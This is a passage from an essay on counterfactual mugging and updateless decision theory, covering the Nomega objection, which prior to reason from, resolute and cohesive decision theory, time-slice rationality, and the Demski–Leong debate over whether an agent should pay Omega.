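|---|---|---|---|
| The terms without the toss | Everything it knows now except the result | Pay | A reason to forget the result and nothing else |
| Yesterday's beliefs | Neither the terms nor the result | Usually pay, if it thought Omega likelier than beings with opposite incentives | Some opinion, yesterday, about beings like Omega |
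| A prior without experience | Nothing it has ever observed | Depends on the prior | A defensible prior over every possible world, and the means to find the best policy for all of them |

The expected gain of $4,950 from paying is calculated from the standpoint of an agent that knows the terms of the game but not the result of the toss. The weakness of this standpoint is that it ignores only some of what the agent has learned. The LessWrong post *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?* asks why an agent that updates on meeting Omega should not also update on the coin.

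Nesov concedes that there is no reason in principle to forget the toss but remember Omega. Under UDT, the agent would ideally forget everything and choose one policy for every situation. But forgetting only the toss leaves a problem the agent can solve, and he thinks an agent that notices this will commit to paying.

Convenience alone would be a weak reason to hand over $100, but the shortcut gives the same answer as the full calculation if nothing else depends on how the agent would respond to Omega. The agent can then choose the part of its general policy that deals with Omega separately, and the best choice is to pay, however unlikely Omega was to begin with. If the agent once gave Omega's game a probability of one in a billion, a policy of paying was worth only about $0.000005 to it, but that is still more than zero. Demski's version of the condition is that the prior contains no further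 considerations that would sway the decision, and he finds this implausible for an agent with a realistic prior.

Past beliefs have the advantage that the agent really held them, but it may have held different beliefs at different times. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* replaces the coin with an urn containing one marble, either red or blue. Omega gives the agent 1,000 units of utility if the marble is red, provided the agent would have paid 1,000 if it were blue. The agent has spent years investigating the marble, and its confidence that the marble is red has risen and fallen over that time.

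With equal stakes, a policy of paying is worth 1,000(2*r* − 1), where *r* is the probability of red. If the agent's probability of red was 0.6 at age twenty and 0.4 at thirty, the policy was worth 200 by its beliefs at twenty and −200 by its beliefs at thirty. An instruction to use its earlier beliefs must therefore specify a date. This difficulty is easy to miss in Nesov's version because nobody had any evidence about the toss until Omega announced it.

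The agent's earlier self may also never have imagined a being like Omega. In that case, it assigned no probability to meeting one, not even a low one, and had no policy for the meeting. Demski and Garrabrant point out that UDT makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation.

Macé, Clifton and Kollin propose a fix in *Open-minded updatelessness*. When their agent becomes aware of a possibility it had never conceived of, it works out the prior it should have had at the outset, given what it can now conceive of, and follows the policy that this prior recommends. They distinguish this from updating because the agent is assigning a probability to something that had none, rather than revising its probabilities in light of evidence.

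They illustrate this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each would rather the other swerved. Alice's opponent can predict her, so she plans never to swerve, expecting the opponent to foresee this and give way. When the opponent drives straight on, it occurs to Alice for the first time that some opponents are crazy and never swerve. With the example's payoffs, she should now swerve if, at the outset, she should have given crazy opponents a probability above one tenth.

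An agent surprised by Omega could likewise add Omega's game, with both results of the toss, to the possibilities it should have considered, and then pay. But this works only if the agent was already updateless. Macé and colleagues define the outset as the point of view from which the agent decides to become updateless. If Nesov's agent makes that decision after hearing "tails", its outset already includes the result. Adding possibilities it failed to think of does not bring back heads, which it has ruled out. Macé and colleagues also leave open how an agent should set the new prior, so two agents could follow the same procedure and disagree about whether to pay.

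An agent that reasons from a prior without experience doesn't have to choose a starting date, because that prior comes before all evidence. This approach is closest to the ideal form of UDT, and Demski and Garrabrant agree that the theory works when the prior already contains every possibility. However, the agent can no longer consider Omega in isolation.

### Nomega

In 2020 a LessWrong contributor argued that UDT might tell the agent to refuse. Suppose that before the encounter the agent considers Omega and another being, Nomega, equally likely. Nomega pays $10,000 only to those who would refuse Omega's request.

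| Situation | Probability | Would pay Omega | Would refuse Omega |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omega, heads | 0.25 | +$10,000 | $0 |
| Omega, tails | 0.25 | −$100 | $0 |
| Nomega | 0.50 | $0 | +$10,000 |
| **Expected value** | | **$2,475** | **$5,000** |

With these numbers, an agent that chooses its policy before it knows whether Omega or Nomega exists should plan to refuse. Meeting Omega rules out Nomega, but the agent learns at the same moment that the coin landed tails. If it is justified in ignoring Nomega, it seems equally justified in ignoring the possibility of heads, and then it should still refuse.

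The result depends on the probability of one half. Let *n* be the probability of Nomega and 1 − *n* the probability of Omega, with both beings infallible. A policy of paying is worth 4,950(1 − *n*) dollars and a policy of refusing is worth 10,000*n*. Paying is better when

4,950(1 − *n*) > 10,000*n*, or *n* < 4,950/14,950 ≈ 0.331.

The agent will most likely meet neither being, but that possibility adds the same amount to the expected value of both policies, so only the ratio between the probabilities of meeting Omega and Nomega matters. Paying is better as long as Nomega is less than 0.495 times as likely as Omega. This threshold depends on the size of Nomega's prize. If the prize were $100,000, Nomega would have to be less than about a twentieth as likely as Omega.

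Several people replied that Omega has appeared and Nomega has not, so the agent has excellent evidence for Omega and none for Nomega. But this argument relies on updated probabilities, so it cannot help a defender of paying who refuses to update on the coin. It would work only if the agent reasoned from a state of knowledge that includes Omega's terms but not the result of the toss, and whether the agent may reason from that state is the point in dispute.

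A better reply is that Nomega is the more complicated hypothesis. A description of Nomega has to include Omega's game and add a being that works out how people would behave in it and pays the refusers. Under the Solomonoff prior, which favours worlds that short computer programs can generate, each additional bit of program length halves a world's weight. A defender of paying suggested that Nomega might need a hundred more bits than Omega, but two are enough. One extra bit makes Nomega half as likely as Omega, which leaves refusing very slightly ahead, while two make it a quarter as likely, which puts paying well ahead.

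The reply works against Nomega because Nomega's definition mentions Omega, but other beings could reward refusal without being defined that way. Demski imagines a Lizard World, whose inhabitants value ordinary updating for its own sake and richly reward anyone whose policy conforms to it. An agent that initially gave Lizard World a probability of one half would refuse Omega on Earth if the lizards' reward was large enough. Lizard World has its own complexity, but describing it does not require describing Omega's offer.

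This problem is worse for an updateless agent than for an ordinary one. An updating agent can also start with strange beliefs about rewards in another world, but Lizard World stops influencing it once it has good evidence that it lives on Earth. An updateless agent never changes the weights it gives to possible worlds, so it may keep trying to please the lizards indefinitely.

A commenter on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* objected that worlds that punish a given act might cancel out worlds that reward it. Demski agreed that he had overstated the danger, but he doubted that everything would cancel. He thought an agent whose broad prior wasn't designed to deal with the problem would still often act on possibilities that look delusional from its actual situation.

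Nesov's main reply is that the Nomega argument would leave no thought experiment with a definite answer. If one may add a being that rewards refusal, one may equally add a being that pays $50,000 to people who would pay Omega, or beings that reward either choice in any other decision problem. The convention must therefore be to leave such beings out. A contributor to *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?* gives the same defence, saying that thought experiments test particular features of a decision theory, and that one should change the experiment if the relative frequency of muggers and anti-muggers begins to affect the answer.

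The contributor who proposed Nomega replied that people can ignore imaginary gods in Newcomb's problem because Omega is already there when they choose. In counterfactual mugging, they have to commit before they know whether any such being exists, so the commitment is a bet on one imaginary god over another. It resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God for the sake of an infinite reward. That argument is weak because a different god might reward disbelief. The contributor concluded that it is better not to commit at all.

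But Nesov points out that declining to commit is also a policy with its own expected value, and there is no special reason to treat it as the default. If the agent knows nothing in particular about the imaginary beings, the incentives they might create almost certainly cancel out, leaving only Omega's offer, whose terms are known. Nesov thinks the agent should refuse if it knows that a Nomega is involved.

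Nesov seems right about what the puzzle means. It is about Omega, so an answer that depends on Nomega, a being it doesn't mention, answers a different question. But leaving Nomega out by convention means choosing to reason from a state of knowledge that includes the terms of Omega's offer without the result of the toss. We can stipulate that in a puzzle, whereas an agent that really met Omega would need its own reasons to think that nothing else in its prior depended on its answer.

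### How far back to go

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises a more general worry about all views on which agents should follow the policy they would have wanted to commit to from some earlier position. He cannot tell what these views recommend, because it is unclear which position to judge policies from. He does not think they fail merely because they sometimes require people to accept a guaranteed loss of money.

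An agent that goes back to an earlier state of its own knowledge could stop at last week, in childhood, or at some state before birth in which it knows nothing about the world. For the state before birth, someone would have to decide whether the agent knows basic logic, and how likely it should think it is to be born into a world where 2 + 2 is not 4. Real earlier states are often poor guides, too. A person who has rejected their childhood religion has little reason to want a policy chosen by the child who belonged to it. One could imagine a much better informed child, but that child must also be ignorant of exactly the right things, such as how the coin landed. Carlsmith notes that nobody may ever have been in the right earlier position, and says that he does not know how to identify it.

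His worry applies differently to each candidate. The agent actually held yesterday's beliefs, but they may be foolish. A prior without experience does not favor any date, but nobody can say in detail what it contains. The third candidate, the terms without the toss, is the clearest when Omega uses a coin, because it is easy to remove one random event from a description. It is much less clear when Omega uses a mathematical fact instead.

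A commenter on Demski's post *Two Types of Updatelessness* considers an Omega that would have paid $100 if the second prime number had been 4, and otherwise asks for $1. To forget that the second prime is 3, an agent would have to forget how to count, and it would then hardly be able to understand the offer. Demski gives a harder example, a bet on whether some large number is prime. The agent knows various quick tests that give partial evidence, and Demski sees no clear line between using too many of them to be updateless enough and using too few to choose a good policy.

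The commenter first proposed that the agent reason from its ignorance of how Omega chose that particular fact. Demski objected to borrowing Omega's beliefs because some muggings are bad deals. An agent should not give up $10 for the sake of $1,000,000 in a world it always thought incredibly unlikely, just because Omega considered that world likely. The commenter came to agree that paying when the statement was "the second prime is 4" was probably a mistake, but added that how Omega chooses the statement still matters. If Omega searches for complicated false statements and bets only on those, the agent should refuse even when it cannot tell that the statement is false.

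The same condition applies to the coin, since the even odds behind the $4,950 are right only if Omega would have played the game whichever way the coin landed. Nesov's stipulations guarantee this, so a coin makes the standpoint easier to specify, but they do not explain why the agent should adopt it instead of the beliefs it actually had.

### The same toss every week

An agent that judges the deal without using its knowledge of the toss also has to decide how long to keep doing so. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* describes a case in which Omega returns a week after the agent has paid and asks for another $100 based on the same toss. In the third week Omega asks again and explains that it will return every week forever. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have brought $10,000 in every week for which it predicted the agent would pay.

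This differs from the repeated game with a fresh coin each time, in which paying can bring the agent real money later. Here the agent has lost once and for all. After a hundred weeks it has handed over $10,000. Judged before the toss, paying for those hundred weeks was worth

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $10,000 = $495,000,

which is a hundred times the value of paying once. Every payment has the same merits as the first, so an agent that holds to the earlier standpoint pays forever.

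Demski expects many readers to feel by the hundredth week that they are wasting money on a world that never existed. Several commenters did not share this intuition. One said the case was like a single mugging in which Omega asks for a recurring payment, and another thought it was a good bet even over fifty years. Demski accepted that the example would persuade only people who already had the intuition.

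The commenters are right that repetition gives the agent no new reason to stop, since it learned everything relevant about the coin in the first week. If the hundredth payment is foolish because the coin did not land heads, so was the first. Someone who would pay at first and later stop therefore needs a principle that makes it matter how long ago the agent learned the result. Demski proposes such a principle, which he calls Eventual Learning. At each time, the agent reasons from one of its past belief states, and that state must move forward without limit as time passes. The agent can be updateless about recent news, but it eventually updates on every fact it learns.

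Suppose, for example, that the agent always reasons from its beliefs of ten weeks ago, and that before Omega arrived its beliefs favoured paying beings like Omega. For the first ten weeks it reasons from beliefs that predate Omega's arrival, so it pays $1,000 in all. From the eleventh week those beliefs include the announcement, so it refuses. It never reasons from knowing the terms but not the result of the toss, because it learned both at once. If a new coin were tossed each week and the result announced just before the request, the same agent would keep paying, because its ten-week-old beliefs would never include the latest result.

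This flexibility gives the agent an incentive to change itself into one that never catches up, because before the toss it would have preferred a lag of twenty weeks to one of ten, and an even longer lag to that. Demski has an imaginary critic raise this objection. He answers that nobody has proved that an agent following UDT would avoid changing itself either, and that an agent with a broad and ignorant prior probably shouldn't trust that prior forever. He does not claim that Eventual Learning is a requirement of rationality.

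He also sketches a way of paying only some of the time. Omega makes five requests based on one toss, and the agent starts with $500. The agent maximises the product of its final wealth on heads and on tails, rather than the average, as if the two outcomes were parties to a bargain.

| Requests granted | Final wealth on heads | Final wealth on tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
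| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The agent grants two requests, whereas one that maximised the average would grant all five. Demski admits that the bargain is hard to motivate, because the agent on heads has nothing to offer the agent on tails. Maximising this product gives the same answer as maximising the average logarithm of wealth at even odds. An agent with logarithmic utility, for whom each further dollar matters less, would therefore choose the same policy while always reasoning from its original standpoint. The shrinking balance on tails limits its payments, and a single large request would have the same effect.

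Eventual Learning takes into account how long ago the agent learned something, but it does not limit the lag before the agent must reason from it. It therefore does not determine how the agent should respond to Nesov's single request. An agent with no lag refuses at once, while an agent with a one-day lag reasons from what it believed yesterday, before it had heard of Omega.

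## Whether a plan the agent never made can bind it

Suppose the agent has settled on an earlier standpoint from which paying Omega is clearly the better policy. It still knows that the coin landed tails and that it could keep its $100, so it needs a reason to do now what it would have chosen then. Philosophers who study choice over time have proposed reasons for agents to carry out plans they made and later partly regret, so their work is the natural place to look.

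### Myopic, sophisticated and resolute choice

In a variant of the game, the agent hears about it before the toss, and a lawyer offers to sell it, for $1,000, a contract that will force it to pay if Omega asks. Omega makes an infallible prediction after the agent accepts or declines.

```
Before the toss
├── Buy the contract
│     ├── heads: +$9,000
│     └── tails: −$1,100  (the contract forces payment)
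└── Decline
      ├── heads: +$10,000 if Omega predicts payment, otherwise $0
      └── tails: Omega asks for $100
            ├── pay: −$100
            └── refuse: $0
```

Before the toss, the most valuable plan is to decline the contract and pay on tails. A myopic agent starts on whichever plan looks best at the time, without considering whether it will follow through. It declines the contract, but when it hears "tails", it recalculates and refuses to pay. Omega foresaw this, so the agent would have received nothing on heads either.

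A sophisticated agent works backwards from the end of the decision tree. It predicts that it will refuse to pay on tails if it is free to, so it values declining the contract at $0 and buys it. A resolute agent declines the contract and then pays on tails, because that was its plan.

| Agent | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Sophisticated | $9,000 | −$1,100 | $3,950 |
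| Resolute | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |

Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), and his case rests on comparisons like the one between the last two rows. The sophisticated agent ends up $1,000 poorer than the resolute one however the coin lands, because it pays that amount only to stop itself from departing from a plan it approves of. McClennen thought a rational agent should be able to get the same benefit for free by keeping to the plan.

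The comparison is less helpful to the resolute agent once it has seen tails, because it can then do better than both rows by refusing, and the lawyer's fee is no longer at stake. A critic can agree with McClennen that being resolute is attractive and still deny that the agent has a reason to pay when asked.

Schwarz (2021), in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, takes the critic's side. He distinguishes plans that an agent could rationally choose if it could settle everything in advance from plans that it could rationally carry out one step at a time. He argues that an agent directly controls only its present act and should treat its later acts like those of another person, so the planning perspective credits the agent with control it doesn't have. In a follow-up post, *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, he looks for conditions under which the two kinds of plan coincide, but considers only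 cases where no relevant information about the world arrives between the choices. This excludes counterfactual mugging, where the agent learns that the coin landed tails.

### Assurances and threats

David Gauthier's "Assure and Threaten" (1994) offers a more selective defence of keeping to plans. Suppose two farmers have crops that ripen a week apart. One would like help this week and can get it only by sincerely assuring the other of help next week. By next week, the first farmer has already received the help, and returning it takes a day's work. Gauthier thinks the farmer should return it, because carrying out the plan leaves the farmer better off than never having adopted it.

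A failed threat is different. Someone threatens to do something ruinous to both parties unless the other gives way, and the other refuses. Carrying out the threat would leave the threatener worse off than if they had never made it, so on Gauthier's view they have no reason to do so.

Gauthier's test gives conflicting results in Omega's game, even for an agent that did plan to pay. Before the toss, the plan is worth $4,950 more than having no plan, so it resembles the farmer's assurance. But once the coin has landed tails, carrying out the plan leaves the agent $100 worse off than if it had never adopted it, so it resembles the failed threat. The farmer doesn't face this difficulty, because the neighbour has already helped by the time the farmer has to return the favour. An agent that relied on Gauthier to justify paying would have to explain why it should apply the test using the expectations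 it had before the toss.

Nesov's agent didn't even give an assurance or form an intention. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, notes that the theories of McClennen, Gauthier and Michael Bratman, a philosopher who works on intention and planning, depend on the agent having planned or committed itself earlier.

A vaguer plan might be enough to bind an agent. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues that rationality includes a norm to fill in the details of plans that an agent has made only in outline. Someone who resolved years ago to be the kind of person that reliable predictors reward could count paying Omega as one of the missing details. But this norm applies only to agents who have an outline to fill in, and the agent in question has never thought about predictors.

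### A rule that asks for no earlier plan

Meacham proposes a rule, cohesive decision theory, that requires no such history. Roughly, an agent should perform the act it would have wanted to bind itself to perform.

The exact statement needs two definitions. A decision problem consists of the agent's current credences (its degrees of belief), its current utilities and the acts available to it. A comprehensive strategy assigns one of the available acts to every decision problem. Meacham scores each comprehensive strategy *CS* by its cohesive expected utility:

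CoEU(*CS*) = Σ *ic*(*w* : *CS*) × *iu*(*w*)

The sum runs over all possible worlds *w*. *iu*(*w*) is the utility the agent initially gave to world *w*, and *ic*(*w* : *CS*) is its initial credence in *w*, supposing that it follows the strategy. The agent should perform the act that a highest-scoring strategy assigns to the problem it now faces.

Suppose two strategies differ only in their response to the problem "I am certain that the coin landed tails, and Omega wants $100". Let *g* be the agent's initial credence that it is in Omega's game, with heads and tails equally likely. If nothing else in its initial credences depends on this response, the strategy that pays scores higher by *g* × $4,950. The agent therefore pays whenever *g* is above zero.

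This calculation treats following a strategy as evidence about Omega's prediction. On a causal reading, paying is the better strategy only if the agent's strategy influences the prediction.

The rule doesn't require willpower or foresight. As under UDT, the agent ranks the strategies without using what it has learned, then uses that information to look up its act in the top-ranked strategy.

Meacham expects people to ask why an agent should do what seems reasonable by its initial credences rather than its current ones. He replies that if "reasonable" means whatever maximises expected utility by current credences, the objector has presupposed the standard theory. If it means whatever cohesive decision theory recommends, an agent that follows that theory is already doing what is reasonable. Cohesive decision theory has to be justified instead by giving the intuitively correct verdicts across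 many cases.

That is a fair reply to the charge of irrationality, but it provides little support for paying Omega. People disagree sharply about counterfactual mugging, so the case can't count as evidence for the rule. The support has to come from elsewhere, and Meacham admits that the rule has counterintuitive results. In one example, an alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere of the local bar but believes she will drink if she goes. Her best strategy is to go and stay sober, so the rule requires her to go even though she will probably drink.

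The rule also depends on which credences count as initial, so the question of which earlier standpoint to use comes up again. Meacham finds it arbitrary to use the first credences the agent ever had, and prefers the credences it ought to have with no evidence at all. The choice matters especially for an agent that has known the coin landed tails for as long as it has had beliefs. Such an agent refuses if the rule uses its first credences, which already exclude heads, but pays if the rule uses the credences it ought to have with no evidence.

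Meacham discusses a similar case, a Newcomb problem in which the agent's initial credences include the contents of both boxes. He says an evidential agent that can bind itself will still take both boxes, and nobody can reproach it for failing to get rich, because it never expected taking one box to make it rich. An agent that has always known that Omega's coin landed tails could likewise say that it never expected to get rich by paying.

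### Losing for want of a power to bind oneself

Meacham devised his rule in answer to Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, who hold in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2003) that an agent can predictably do badly without being irrational. In one of their examples, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one by one, speeding up so that he finishes in a finite time. Eve likes apple, but God will expel her from the Garden if she takes infinitely many pieces. If she is sure that taking one piece doesn't affect whether she takes the others, she always does better by taking the piece in front of her, so she takes them all and is expelled.

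Planning to stop after a million pieces doesn't help Eve, because she can revise the plan when the next piece arrives, and one more piece is still worth having. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that she makes no mistake at any point and suffers because she cannot bind herself. They also reject a further norm that condemns her sequence of choices as a whole, because people face decisions one at a time and such a norm could not motivate them at any of those times.

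If they are right, someone who refuses Omega can accept that agents who would have paid do better on average and still deny that this reflects badly on refusing. The refuser lacks a useful power, much as a person without a car lacks something useful. Arntzenius and colleagues agree that rational people should welcome the power to bind themselves, for instance by becoming people who follow their plans unreflectively, but they don't think that people who lack this power should act as if they had it.

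Meacham objects that Eve cannot bind herself, so saying she would have been fine with that power only tells us about a different situation. He would excuse a decision rule for leading to disaster if no rule could avoid it without binding. But cohesive decision theory allows Eve to stop after finitely many pieces without binding, so this excuse does not apply to the standard theory.

His objection is stronger for the apple than for the coin. Eve ends up worse off than if she had refused every piece, and she can see this afterward. An agent that refuses to pay Omega on tails has no such regret, because no other choice would have left it richer in the actual world. Refusing counts as a loss only when the agent's payoff is averaged over heads as well as tails.

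Agents may also not always gain from being able to fix a plan in advance. Schwarz describes a game with an opaque box that contains $100 if a predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. A second box is always empty. The agent can take one box or both, or let a coin toss decide, and the predictor cannot foresee the result of the toss. The agent must then bet on whether the predictor was right about how many boxes it took. Betting that the predictor was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

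On the form of CDT that Schwarz favours, an agent that takes these decisions one at a time takes one box, backs the predictor and gets $125. An agent that chooses a whole plan can't settle on doing the same, because while it expects to find a full box, taking both boxes and betting against the predictor would bring $175. The only plan it can settle on is to toss the coin and bet against the predictor, which is worth $75 on average because the box is as likely to be empty as full. The agent that can plan is therefore $50 worse off. Schwarz regards the situation as unusual, and it differs from Omega's game, but it shows that the course an agent would have bound itself to isn't always the best one for it.

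### Selves at different times

The appeal to an earlier self assumes that an agent has some special tie to the person it used to be. In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Hedden denies this for belief. A time-slice is a person at one moment, and Hedden argues that the relation between two time-slices of one person matters no more to rationality than the relation between two different people. On this view, what someone ought to believe now doesn't directly depend on what they believed before. Their beliefs about their own past opinions should play the same role as their beliefs about anyone else's.

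One of Hedden's arguments uses a teletransporter that destroys a woman's body in New York and creates exact duplicates in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers dispute whether either duplicate is the same person as the original, but Hedden thinks we can work out what the Los Angeles duplicate ought to believe from her evidence without settling that dispute. If the same holds for action, a duplicate who learns that Omega's coin landed tails shouldn't need a theory of personal identity to decide whether to hand over $100. She would need one if her only reason to pay were that she herself had once planned to.

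Hedden also rejects one of the main arguments for consistency over time. If an agent revises its beliefs irregularly, a bookmaker can sell it bets at two different times that each look fair when it buys them but together guarantee a loss of about $5. Many philosophers conclude that such an agent is irrational. Hedden compares its earlier and later selves to the players in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Two people can both defect without either being irrational, and he sees no reason to judge two selves differently.

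DiGiovanni applies this view to updateless reasoning. Forming an intention doesn't oblige one's later self to follow it, any more than endorsing a social norm obliges other people to comply. People often carry out ordinary intentions because something else makes it easier. Someone at the gym may feel that going home would waste the trip, and someone who has promised to keep a secret usually has a conscience that makes telling it unpleasant. Nothing similar makes it easier to give Omega $100.

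Carlsmith puts the opposite intuition well, using Derek Parfit's story of a driver who rescues a traveller from the desert only if he predicts that the traveller will pay on reaching the city. If the traveller would gladly have rigged up a bomb to punish himself for not paying, Carlsmith asks, why not skip the bomb and simply pay? DiGiovanni answers with another story. The traveller is already safe in the city when he is joined by his mother, who cares about his survival as much as he does. The driver, who is frail and harmless, demands that she burn $5. She shares all the traveller's aims, but burning the money would do nothing for them, and on the time-slice view the traveller's later self is in her position.

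Hedden's view does less damage to Meacham's rule than to McClennen's, however. Meacham also gives a version of the rule that uses the agent's present utilities and its present estimate of what its initial credences might have been:

CoEU₂(*CS*) = Σ*ᵢ* *cr*(*icᵢ*) Σ*ⱼ* *icᵢ*(*wⱼ* : *CS*) × *u*(*wⱼ*)

Here *cr*(*icᵢ*) is the agent's present credence that its initial credences were *icᵢ*, and *u* is its present utility. The formula uses only the agent's present attitudes. If "initial credences" means the credences anybody ought to have without evidence, the formula doesn't refer to the agent's own past either.

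Hedden can hardly object to such credences, because he believes in them. He holds that there is one rational set of probabilities prior to all evidence, and that at any moment a person should believe whatever those probabilities support given their total present evidence. A time-slice that has just heard "tails" could accept this as an account of belief and still use the prior probabilities to choose its policy. So the claim that rationality concerns the agent at a time doesn't by itself settle whether the agent should pay. It removes one reason for paying, that a past self wanted it, but the agent must still decide which of two sets of probabilities, both available to it now, to act on.

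### Deferring to someone who knows less

People defer to doctors and weather forecasters because those experts know more than they do. An agent that pays Omega because its earlier self would have chosen to pay seems to defer to a self that knows less, since the later self knows everything the earlier self knew and also how the coin landed.

Under the philosophical principle called Reflection, people should defer in advance to the beliefs they expect to have later. Hedden would replace it with a principle of deferring to whoever one considers an expert, whether oneself or someone else. On either principle, the earlier self should defer to the later one about the coin. Meacham notes exceptions. Someone who knows that a coin landed heads, and that they will forget this before they can bet on it, has good reason to want their later self to bet on heads anyway. But that is because the earlier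 self knows more, so the exception doesn't apply to Nesov's agent, who has forgotten nothing.

A defender of paying can answer that the two selves disagree only about whether the $10,000 should still count when the agent decides what to do. They accept the same payoffs, and the earlier self agrees that someone who hears "tails" from Omega should be certain of tails. The later self's extra knowledge makes it a better judge only of how the coin landed, and the two already agree on that.

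This reply answers the simple objection that an agent who pays is deferring to someone who knows less. How far it supports paying depends on why the earlier self gave weight to heads. If the only reason was that it didn't know how the coin would land, the later self is right to drop that weight once it learns the result. But if the weight also reflects how much the agent cares about what happens on heads, learning the result gives it no reason to care less.

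A reader of DiGiovanni's post similarly says that the agent cares about its later self in both branches before the toss, but stops caring about the heads branch once it sees tails. DiGiovanni assumes that the two selves share their values, and on this second reading they no longer do. The defender then has to show that the agent ought to have gone on caring. The earlier self's opinion can't establish that, since the later self's opinion is equally the agent's own.

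### Cooperating with one's past self

Someone who wants to pay can also do so without claiming that decision theory recommends it. On this proposal, decision theory identifies the best choice given what an agent knows, but under a separate principle of commitment, the agent should cooperate with its past self or be loyal to it. People do something like this when they get up early because they told themselves the night before that they would. An agent that pays Omega for this reason can admit that it is giving away $100 for nothing, and it needn't believe that it affects any other possible world.

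The proposal has some appeal in Parfit's hitchhiker. The hitchhiker is alive because his past self was someone who would pay, so paying resembles returning a favour. In counterfactual mugging, when the coin lands tails, the past self's willingness to pay has brought the agent nothing, and paying now brings the past self nothing either. Hedden's comparison with the prisoner's dilemma therefore fails here, because in that game both players gain if both cooperate.

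The agent can't justify paying by thinking of itself as a person extended over time, of whom the present self is only a part. That thought can justify resisting a temptation, because the person's whole life goes better if they resist. But if the coin landed tails, the agent's whole life goes $100 worse if it pays. To reach a different answer, the agent would have to include in the "whole" a life that it never had.

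An agent could still value loyalty to its past self at more than $100. Paying would then get it something it wants, as when people keep a pointless promise for the sake of having kept it. But this gives an agent without that preference no reason to pay. An agent with the preference would lose something it values by refusing, whereas in Nesov's version it loses nothing by refusing.

Loyalty to a past self also requires that the past self made a commitment or had a wish to honour. A meta-commitment could cover a predictor the past self had never heard of, but our agent's past self made none. The agent could instead honour what its past self would have wanted if someone had described the game to it, but the past self never had that wish, so honouring it would amount to following Meacham's rule. The wishes it did have were ordinary ones, such as having more money rather than less, and on tails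 the agent serves those by keeping the $100.

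## Judging a way of deciding by what it recommends in advance

An agent that never made a plan can still judge its way of deciding by considering what it would recommend in cases that have not come up yet. Abram Demski defended paying on this ground in a long LessWrong exchange that began in December 2019, when Chris Leong asked why anybody should pay. Leong leaned towards paying, but he wanted an argument that would convince an agent that hears of the game and the result together, and he thought the usual arguments would not.

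### Acting as if one had committed

Payers often argue that the agent would have committed to paying if it had known about the game. Leong grants this and asks why it matters, since the agent did not know and did not commit. He also grants that a refuser would have missed out on $10,000 had the coin landed heads, but he thinks this is irrelevant once it has landed tails. Repeating the point therefore does not answer his objection.

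He then contrasts Omega's game with Newcomb's problem, where a late adopter that takes only the opaque box almost certainly finds the million, and so turns out to have been the kind of agent that the predictor rewards. In Omega's game, an agent that has seen tails would rather turn out to have been uncommitted. If it refuses to pay, it does turn out to have been uncommitted, and it keeps its $100.

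| Situation | Acting as if committed | Acting as if uncommitted |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, opaque box | Takes one box and almost certainly finds $1,000,000 | Takes both and almost certainly gets only $1,000 |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, already in the city | Pays the driver who rescued him | Keeps the fare, if the driver misjudged him |
| Omega's game, after tails | Pays $100 and receives nothing | Keeps the $100 |

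If the driver is infallible, the hitchhiker cannot keep the fare, because a traveller who was going to keep it would still be in the desert. If Omega is infallible, the agent can still either pay or refuse on tails, because Omega asks refusers for money as often as payers. LessWrong's entry *Counterfactual Mugging* describes this difference in Demski's terms. In "all-upside" cases such as the first two, being updateless gives a better result in the agent's own situation. Omega's game is a "mixed-upside" case, where the benefit goes to other possible selves.

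Leong's contrast shows that a good argument for taking one box need not be a good argument for paying Omega. Some other argument for paying could still succeed.

### Thinking ahead

Demski starts from the premise that people study decision problems partly to work out how they would like to decide in future. When he thinks about Omega's game now, he wants to be someone who pays, so he counts it in a decision procedure's favour if it leads to paying. He regards this as a test of reasoning, not a commitment. On this test, a procedure is worse if it is dynamically inconsistent, meaning that what the agent would commit to differs from what it later prefers.

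People often change their minds without failing this test. Someone may set out for the grocery store, learn that it is closed and go home. But it would be strange to decide to go to the store even if it turned out to be closed, and then turn back on learning that it was. Demski thinks a CDT agent does something like this. Before the toss, it wants its later self to hand over $100 if the coin lands tails. When the coin lands tails, it refuses, although its earlier preference already allowed for that outcome.

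The comparison is partly fair, but a trip to a closed store would benefit nobody. The purpose of the earlier preference for paying on tails was to win the prize on heads. An agent who refuses to pay can say that the instruction made sense while the prize was still possible, but that following it now achieves nothing.

Demski also addresses when an agent should assess its procedure. If an EDT agent asks which acts will have the highest expected value in each future situation, as judged in that situation, it will always endorse EDT, because EDT already uses that standard. If it instead asks which procedure has the highest expected value by its present estimate, it will choose Son of EDT. It will not change back when it meets Omega, because by then it will regard paying as the best act.

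Demski argues that people should judge a way of deciding by its results, because its point is to get good results. This is his answer to the possible objection that a profitable procedure need not be the correct one. He adds that highly capable agents would, if necessary, rewrite themselves to act as they would have committed to act. He asks what "the right decision theory" could mean if not the theory such agents would use.

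Leong agrees that a clash between earlier and later preferences counts against a procedure, but he does not think it is conclusive. He also distinguishes deliberating before a decision from deliberating timelessly. All deliberation comes before the act, including that of someone who is standing in front of Omega and already knows the result.

### Agents with a history

Leong insists that his agent has not considered the problem ahead of time. Demski doubts that this is a useful way to set up a decision problem. Agents face more than one choice, and evolution or a builder shapes them beforehand. He sees no difference in principle between that shaping and thinking ahead, so he wants to know how the agent became confident that it is in Omega's game. If it has learned enough to be sure, it has presumably learned from similar cases, and he expects it to treat this case as it would treat those.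 In a truly isolated case, the agent has had no chance to learn anything, so he would call any behaviour reasonable, including refusing to pay.

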